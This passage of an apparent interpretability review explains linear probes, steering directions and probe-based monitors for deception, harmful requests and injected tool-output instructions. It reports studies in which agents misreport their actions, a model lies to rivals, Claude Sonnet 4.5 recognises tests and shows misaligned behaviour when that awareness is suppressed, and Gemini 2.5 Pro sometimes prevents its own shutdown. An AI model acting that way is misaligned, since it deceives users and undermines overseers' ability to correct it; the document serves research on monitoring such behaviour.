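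In language models, a probe's weight vector and its pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares them for 150 probes using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median over the real probes was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.71 in the tense example. The weights also depended more than the patterns on the training questions. When each probe was trained five times on different subsets, the two least similar weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the two least similar patterns.

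A researcher can also find the pattern without training a probe. For a concept with two values, the pattern generally points along the difference between the average activations for those values. In the tense example, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0).

This recipe recovers the carrying direction only because N is independent of tense. The pattern comes from regressing each entry of the activation on the concept, so a feature correlated with the concept biases it, as an omitted variable would in any regression. In the earlier network that stores tense and date separately but outputs only the date, the difference of means is (2, 1.6) on the original data. Steering along it changes the output by 1.6, although the network doesn't use tense. Steering along the direction of a probe that reads only the tense entry would leave the output unchanged, so here the predicting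 direction is the better one to steer with. On decorrelated data, the difference of means is (2, 0), and steering along it no longer changes the output.

### Steering with a difference of means

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made an early comparison of the two kinds of direction. They trained probes on true and false statements about which country a city is in, then used the probes' directions to steer two LLaMA-2 models while the models judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Adding the direction was meant to make the model treat a false statement as true, and subtracting it was meant to do the reverse. The scores are normalised like the patching scores, so 1 means the model judged the altered statements as confidently as real ones of the opposite kind.

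| Model | Direction | False treated as true | True treated as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Logistic-regression probe | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Logistic-regression probe | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Difference of means | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The two kinds of probe were almost equally accurate on the Spanish statements, so in the smaller model accuracy did not show which direction would change the answers. Marks and Tegmark explain the difference much as Haufe and colleagues do, saying that logistic regression tilts the probe away from the direction that carries truth in order to avoid interference from another feature.

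But their scaling probably exaggerated the gap. They scaled each vector so that adding it would raise its own probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. For a logistic-regression probe, the resulting vector is the projection of the difference of means onto the probe's direction, so it is shorter than the difference of means unless the two directions coincide. If the cosine between them were 0.3, it would be 0.3 times as long.

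One of their results also shows how a correlated feature can make steering succeed. They computed a difference of means from text that stated no facts and differed only in whether the last word was likely or unlikely. As a truth classifier, it did worse than chance on some datasets, but steering the 13-billion-parameter model with it scored 0.70 and 0.54. They suspect this worked because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be more probable (the correlation between truth and probability was 0.95).

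Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, dealt with the problem of scale by comparing directions at the same side effect, the average change in a model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text. They also tested a whole range of directions between the two extremes, using the formula

(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ_W is the covariance of the activations among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for correlated noise, as a good probe does. A very large λ gives the direction of the difference of means. In the tense example, the formula gives the direction (1 + λ, −1). If N follows a normal distribution, we can calculate how well each direction predicts tense and how much moving the activations along it changes the output of the network that computes h₁ + h₂.

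| λ | Direction | Accuracy as a probe | Change in output for a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | (1, −1) | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 98% | 0.45 |
| 4 | (5, −1) | 89% | 0.78 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 84% | 1 |

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar trade-off for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They scored probes by AUROC. If we draw one example that has the concept and one that lacks it, AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks the first above the second, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probes scored 0.96–0.98, with λ at one to three times the average variance within a label. The difference of means scored 0.60–0.89. Steering worked best with λ at 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives directions closer to the difference of means. The best λ was larger for steering than for prediction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model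 and concept.

The choice of direction matters more for some concepts than for others. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction shifted the model's answers 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect, and a direction between them had 27–56% more effect than the difference of means. When the probe and the steering experiment used the same text, that advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third.

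Switching to the difference of means doesn't always make steering work. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including the probe's weights and the difference of means, and none consistently raised a model's success on new questions, though the tests were small. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering with the difference of means fails when that direction doesn't align with the matrix that converts activations into scores for words. A confident probe also doesn't mean that steering will work on that example. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, the correlation between the probe's confidence and steering's success was −0.002.

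### Which parts of a truth probe matter

A model can also use only part of a probe's direction. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to be deceptive about factual statements and recorded its activations at layer 20, just before it answered "True" or "False". The probe still distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

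Like Diera and Scherp, they used a sparse autoencoder to split each activation into features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here each dᵢ is the fixed direction of one of 16,384 features, and fᵢ is that feature's strength on the current input. They ranked the features by how closely dᵢ aligned with the probe's weights, and then by how much a small change in fᵢ would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

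Next they deleted groups of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ and counted how often the answer changed. "Shared" features were high in both rankings, and "probe-only" features were high only in the probe's.

| Test | Shared | Probe-only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 13–27% | 6% | 1% |
| Average of five resamples | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Held-out statements | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that many of the features the probe weights most heavily mainly produce the probe's reading and don't drive the model's behaviour. But they chose the shared features partly because the output was sensitive to them, and excluded such features from the probe-only group, so the design favours a gap between the two groups. Ranking the features on one set of statements and testing them on another prevents the ranking from fitting quirks of the test statements. This narrows the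 gap to 3.7 points, but the selection rule still gives the shared features an advantage. The probe-only features also changed far more answers than random features did.

Another of their comparisons is more informative. It removed either the probe's whole direction or one of several sets of 16 features.

| Removed from the activation | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
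| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the highest output sensitivity | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The first set of 16 features takes into account both how strongly each feature fires and how closely it aligns with the probe. This set changed more answers than the shared set, even though choosing it required no information about the model's output. Alignment alone is a poor guide because a feature that aligns perfectly with the probe but never fires adds nothing to the activation. Output sensitivity alone was just as poor a guide, so the small overlap between the two rankings doesn't measure how much of the probe's information the model uses. Despite the paper's title, this probe's direction does affect the answers, as Tiwari and colleagues point out.

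The choice of probe may help to explain why. Its direction comes from regressing the activations on the truth labels (and on whether each statement contains a negation), so it is a pattern in the sense of Haufe and colleagues. Tiwari and colleagues left a logistic-regression probe out of the main analysis because its most important features depended on how strongly training penalised large weights. Only about 4 of the top 30 features stayed the same between no penalty and the strongest one they tried, although accuracy on the training data never fell below 98%.

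Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest. In one test on 800 statements, removing them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. This makes sense if the features supply evidence that a statement is true, since without them the model leans towards "False" whether or not the statement is true.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner separation in Gemma-2-2B. Deleting features relevant only to a toxicity probe cut the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Deleting features relevant only to the next token changed it every time and moved the probe's score by only 0.7. For truthfulness, though, deleting the probe-only features changed the token in 25% of cases. Here too, the rule for selecting features favours a separation. An unchanged token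 is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the deleted features, because the token's probability can fall a lot and still be the highest.

### Steering along probes throughout training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested probe directions on a much larger scale, using the Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. It covered six models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000, on four kinds of task. At every model size, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000 onwards. The models had hardly learned anything by step 1,000, so the probes probably scored well mainly because the prompts reveal the answer clearly.

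Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activation and measured how much the score of the designated answer changed relative to its closest rival. For comparison, Xun did the same with random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect of the probe's direction was within two standard deviations of the average random effect. Of the other five effects, one was positive and four were negative, with all four negative effects in the first 2,000 steps. If the 48 results were independent and normally distributed, about two would fall outside this range by chance.

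In the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model, the activation's component along the probe had a typical size of 2.16, so a push of length 1 was not trivially small. Xun also reports that stronger pushes had no more effect. These results are good evidence that pushing along the probe's direction is a poor way to change the answer.

These results are much weaker evidence that the models don't use the information. Steering the network that computes h₁ + h₂ along its probe would also have no effect, however strong the push, although the network's output depends on tense. If the cosine between a probe and its pattern is 0.3, as in the Llama probes above, the part of the pattern perpendicular to the probe is 95% as long as the whole pattern, and steering along the probe doesn't test that part. The negative effects are weak evidence for the same reason. Steering the network that computes h₁ +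 2h₂ along its probe moves the output in the wrong direction, even though the network uses tense in the right direction.

Xun's data suggest that the trained models do use the information. Early in training, the models' answer scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.52 in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 1,000), so a null result from steering is unsurprising at that stage. By the end of training, the AUROC was 0.91 in that model and 0.97 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Something in these models was making the output track the target, yet steering along the probe's direction still had no detectable effect.

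Xun describes the target variable as "increasingly ignored by the readout", the part of the network that turns activations into an answer. The evidence supports this claim only for the probe's direction. Elsewhere, Xun more carefully treats the null result as a test of whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for writing, and suggests choosing directions for their effects. Repeating the experiment at the same layers, with differences of means as the directions, would show whether the choice of direction explains the result. If those directions also had no effect, the model might use the information at another layer or token position, or in a non-linear form.

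### Prosody that models hear but underweight

Peng and Nuched (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, found decodable information that did affect the output. They asked four language models that accept audio about prosody (the pitch, timing and loudness of speech). The clips came in groups with the same or nearly the same words, spoken as a question or a statement, or with different emotions, so a transcript was little help and the models had to use the sound.

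To see whether a layer contained the answer, Peng and Nuchged used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own final conversion into token scores to an earlier activation. It distinguished the correct categories in 8 of 11 combinations of model and dataset, with an AUROC of 0.81 or more. The models' answers reflected much less of this information. Peng and Nuchged compared each model's performance on audio with its performance on a transcript alone and on a transcript that stated the tone in words. On questions and statements, hearing the audio gave three of the models 30–36% of the improvement that stating the tone gave. The fourth, DeSTA2.5, answered "statement" for every clip.

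They then steered each model along the difference of means at the layer where the logit lens worked best. This raised the odds of the matching answer in all 18 combinations of model and contrast. On one emotion dataset, patching from donors with the same words but the opposite category also moved the odds in the expected direction in all 16 tests.

The steering result is less surprising than it looks. The logit lens works best where the activations already favour the right token, so adding the average difference between the categories should raise that token's score. This is almost guaranteed at the last layer, which Peng and Nuchged chose in one case.

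Even so, the experiments fit better with a model that gives prosody too little weight than with one that ignores it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's log-odds for "question" average −3 for spoken questions and −5 for spoken statements. The tone of voice then multiplies the odds of "question" by about seven, but the model still answers "statement" every time, so its answers alone don't reveal the effect.

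Strong enough steering also changes the answers. The model Qwen2.5-Omni correctly labelled 37% of angry clips without steering, and all of them when Peng and Nuchged added a vector equal to twice the average difference between angry and neutral speech. But strong steering also led models to mislabel some clips of the opposite category. Adding the same vector to every clip shifts all the answers in one direction. If a model instead gave prosody more weight, its answers about angry and neutral clips would move in opposite directions.

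The logit lens can also miss information that a model uses. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task such as translating a word. These vectors often worked even when the logit lens couldn't find the correct output at any layer. A non-linear probe could find it in about half of the cases where the paper tried one, so some of the information was present in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect.

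## Purposes for which a predictive probe is enough

For some purposes, a probe only needs to predict a concept accurately, whether or not the model uses that concept. Similarly, a driver needs an accurate fuel gauge even though its needle has no effect on the engine.

### Prediction as a scientific tool

Shmueli lists six scientific functions of predictive modelling, and probes can serve at least three of them: suggesting new hypotheses, comparing different measures of the same thing, and establishing how predictable something is.

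*Legible Failures* (2026) used a probe to suggest a hypothesis, then tested it with an intervention. It studied binding errors, in which a language model mixes up which things in its prompt belong together. A probe on the activations detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested, even when the prompts used unfamiliar vocabulary. This suggests that the activations often contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. The intervention altered the activations whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's, and accuracy rose in all eight models where it was tried.

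Researchers can also use probes to compare measures, such as a question's difficulty for people and the model's own success rate on it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict both from the same activations, recorded before the model began its answer. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.83–0.87 for the human measure and 0.40–0.64 for the model's success rate. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar gap, 0.88 against 0.58, although its human and model-based ratings came from different sets of problems, which could account for some of it. Noise could also account for some of the gap in both papers, since a success rate based on a limited number of attempts is imprecise. The two measures still aren't interchangeable, so someone who wants to know which questions a model will get wrong should train the probe on the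 model's results, even though human difficulty is easier to predict.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for how well probes can predict deception. It uses ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses, mainly from the model Gemma 2 9B. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, while a general-purpose deception probe averaged 0.689. The general probe's poor results therefore can't be explained by a lack of information in the activations. But the benchmark may be too high for any general probe to reach, because a probe trained on one dataset can exploit quirks of that dataset that are unrelated to deception.

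### Probes as monitors

A monitor runs while a model is in use and raises an alarm when it detects something such as deception or a harmful request. Probes are attractive for this because they add little computation. The model has already computed the activations, so only the probe itself has to be run.

The general-purpose probe in that comparison follows a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The model processes the same simple factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two cases apart. In the original tests, which included concealing insider trading, such probes had AUROCs above 0.96. On the ten datasets of Natarajan and colleagues, the AUROC ranged from 0.984, where the model had explicit instructions to lie, to 0.374, where it lied under pressure about facts it knew.

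They then tried 57 other pairs of instructions. The pair that did best on a small validation set raised the average from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset in hindsight raised it to 0.797, though this figure is partly luck because it comes from picking the highest of many scores. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train a probe for each.

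AUROC also doesn't specify how high a score must be to raise an alarm, which the designer of any monitor must decide. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as conflicting orders or faulty tools. Another model judged whether each agent's report to the user matched the record of its actions. The researchers then ran transcripts from Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained their probes on GLM's activations. These probes can't show what Gemini uses, because they don't take Gemini's activations as input, but they could still be good detectors.

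The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. But with the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of harmless turns, it flagged only 7 of the 37 transcripts that contained false claims. At 2% it flagged 21, and at 5% all 37.

A rate of 5% per turn is worse than it sounds. As Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out, if a harmless task has n turns and each has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is

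1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The agents' runs averaged 16 turns, for which the formula gives 15% when p = 1% and 56% when p = 5%. The real figures are probably lower because turns in the same run tend to be similar, but the threshold that caught every false claim could still interrupt a large share of harmless runs.

Gao found a more extreme gap between AUROC and detection when monitors had to predict whether an agent would carry out instructions that an outsider had planted in a tool's output. Each case consisted of ten attempts. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. Two monitors with thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. On two other datasets, monitors that combined activations with visible text did better, catching 64% and 72%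 of positive cases at the 5% setting.

Setting a threshold reliably also takes a minimum amount of data. Suppose a researcher sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The probability that more than 5% of all harmless cases would score above it is at most 0.95ᵐ, because all m cases would have to come from the lowest-scoring 95%. This probability falls below 5% only when m is at least 59. Even a 10% false-alarm rate takes 29 cases to guarantee with 95% confidence, and one of Gao's datasets had only 23 independent harmless cases.

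Google has deployed probes despite these difficulties. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on shorter prompts, because including very long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on new kinds of data, including prompts of around 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in percent.

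| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 |

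The first probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short request barely changes the score of a very long prompt. The second avoids this by taking the highest value of a moving average, but a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce a high score, just as a run of 16 turns does. The selected probe is non-linear. It computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest, which works much better on long prompts.

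Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so that the probe decides the clear cases and Flash decides the uncertain ones. When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the error bars are wide. A combination that cost about one-fiftieth as much to run as Flash still had a lower overall error than Flash alone. None of these improvements required knowing whether Gemini uses the information that the probe detects.

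### Where the causal question returns

A monitor works only while its score remains related to what it is supposed to detect. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the training datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two other collections of harmful requests.

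To find out why, the researchers replaced the harmful content of some requests with harmless content but kept the sentence structure. The probes still labelled 63–92% of these requests as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of those tested. The probes had evidently learned to rely on phrasing that correlated with harmfulness in the training data.

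This is a causal finding, but it is about what produces the probe's score, while a claim about use is about what produces the model's output. A researcher can investigate what produces the score by editing prompts and watching how it changes, without intervening on the activations. When the probe is used as a monitor, the cause of its score is usually the more urgent question.

A correlation in a monitor's training data can also lead people to misinterpret its failure. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a model receives a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the true answer and the answer the task calls for are always the same. On conversations with rivals, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 in one model that had learned in training to lie to every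 rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure did not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the secret number, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore claims only that the truth is still decodable. A monitor needs only that, and better training data were enough to fix the problem.

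Reading a feature that the model uses doesn't guarantee a good monitor either. Suppose a network's output F is +1 when the network deceives and −1 when it doesn't. One entry of its activation vector, h, equals F in English and −F in computer code. Another entry, s, is +1 for English and −1 for code, and the last step computes s × h, which equals F in both cases. Reversing the sign of h always reverses the output, so the network uses h in both English and code. But a probe trained on English text to predict F from h will be wrong every time on code.

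A milder version of this can occur in real activations. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answers are correct. They often did worse on unfamiliar tasks, especially those with long answers, although new probes trained on those tasks could do well. The activations still contained the information but encoded it differently. A causal feature can also be one of many causes. If it accounts for only 10% of deceptive answers, a monitor based on it alone will miss most of the others.

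Unlike monitoring, editing and steering require predicting the effect of changing a model's activations. The steering experiments in the last section showed that even a perfectly accurate probe can be a poor guide to that effect.

### The pragmatic and causal positions

Researchers disagree about how much of this causal work interpretability needs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now judge methods by how well they perform on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger goal such as detecting a deceptive model. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) also want to judge interpretability by its practical results, meaning whether its findings lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field.

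The best argument for the pragmatic position comes from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team measured progress by how accurately these networks could reconstruct activations from a few features, but nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant for any practical purpose. The team learned far more by testing the prediction that probes built on these features would generalise better to new data than ordinary probes. The prediction was mostly false, and this result contributed to the team's decision to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

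Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state their *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer their question, and to show that their evidence identifies it. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would do equally well on the task but fail elsewhere. They think the same disappointing results with sparse autoencoders show that the training data had not determined which features would generalise. They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supports, often because of verbs such as "encodes".

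Nanda and colleagues accept that a method can overfit to a proxy task. Their example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying, which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They recommend continuing to look for ways in which the task could differ from the goal, and testing on different data. They doubt that researchers can find better methods without this kind of feedback. Joshi and colleagues would answer that passing one more test shows only that the method works under one more change, whereas researchers can use a stated assumption to identify which changes to worry about. But such assumptions can be hard to check in a large model, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that interventional evidence takes substantial resources to gather and that counterfactual claims about individual prompts remain largely unverifiable.

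Nanda and colleagues support their position with an example that also illustrates the causal side's concern. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model was good at recognising tests. When researchers there subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This result was useful because it gave Anthropic a reason to doubt the original 0%. However, we could treat 8% as the rate in ordinary use only if we knew that the intervention removed the model's awareness of being tested and changed nothing else that affects its behaviour. Joshi and colleagues warn that a steering direction may mix several concepts.

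The pragmatic side also uses causal methods when a question requires them. Nanda and colleagues describe a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes prevented its own shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its assigned maths problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This intervention on the prompt tested the explanation without examining activations.

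The two positions are easiest to reconcile for monitors. A monitor's error rate in a particular setting is an estimand that involves no claim about what the model uses. Gao proposes that researchers specify what the alarm should predict, when the probe reads the activations, what counts as one case and how they set the threshold. They would also compare the probe with a detector that sees only the text available at the same moment. A pragmatist could accept these requirements, and meeting them would give Joshi and colleagues the precise claim they ask for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise treats explanations pragmatically, as tools for prediction and control, and calls for working out which questions the available evidence can answer.

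The disagreement matters most when nobody can measure the error rate directly. Google can check how often a probe raises a false alarm on thousands of ordinary prompts, but nobody has a comparable collection of deceptive outputs from future models. Anyone who expects a probe to work on those models needs a reason to think its score will still track deception, and knowing what produces both the score and the deception would help provide one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar case for using interpretability to find out whether a model's test results reflect a general ability or task-specific shortcuts.

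The table gives the least evidence that would support each of four claims about a concept and a probe.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | A stated kind of probe beats a stated baseline on held-out examples | The probe may rely on a correlated feature, and the model may not use the concept |
| The probe is useful for detection | With a threshold fixed in advance, it has acceptable rates of misses and false alarms on new data from the intended setting, and is more accurate or cheaper than a text-only detector | The error rates may change in another setting, and the model may not use the concept |
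| The model uses the concept for an output | Changing what the activations carry about the concept, with correlated features held fixed, changes that output more than comparable control interventions do, and the effect doesn't depend on a normally dormant pathway | The model may not use the concept for other outputs or prompts |
| The direction is usable for control | Changing activations along it shifts behaviour as intended on new prompts, more than random directions do and with acceptable side effects | The model may not normally use the concept, or may use it along a different direction |
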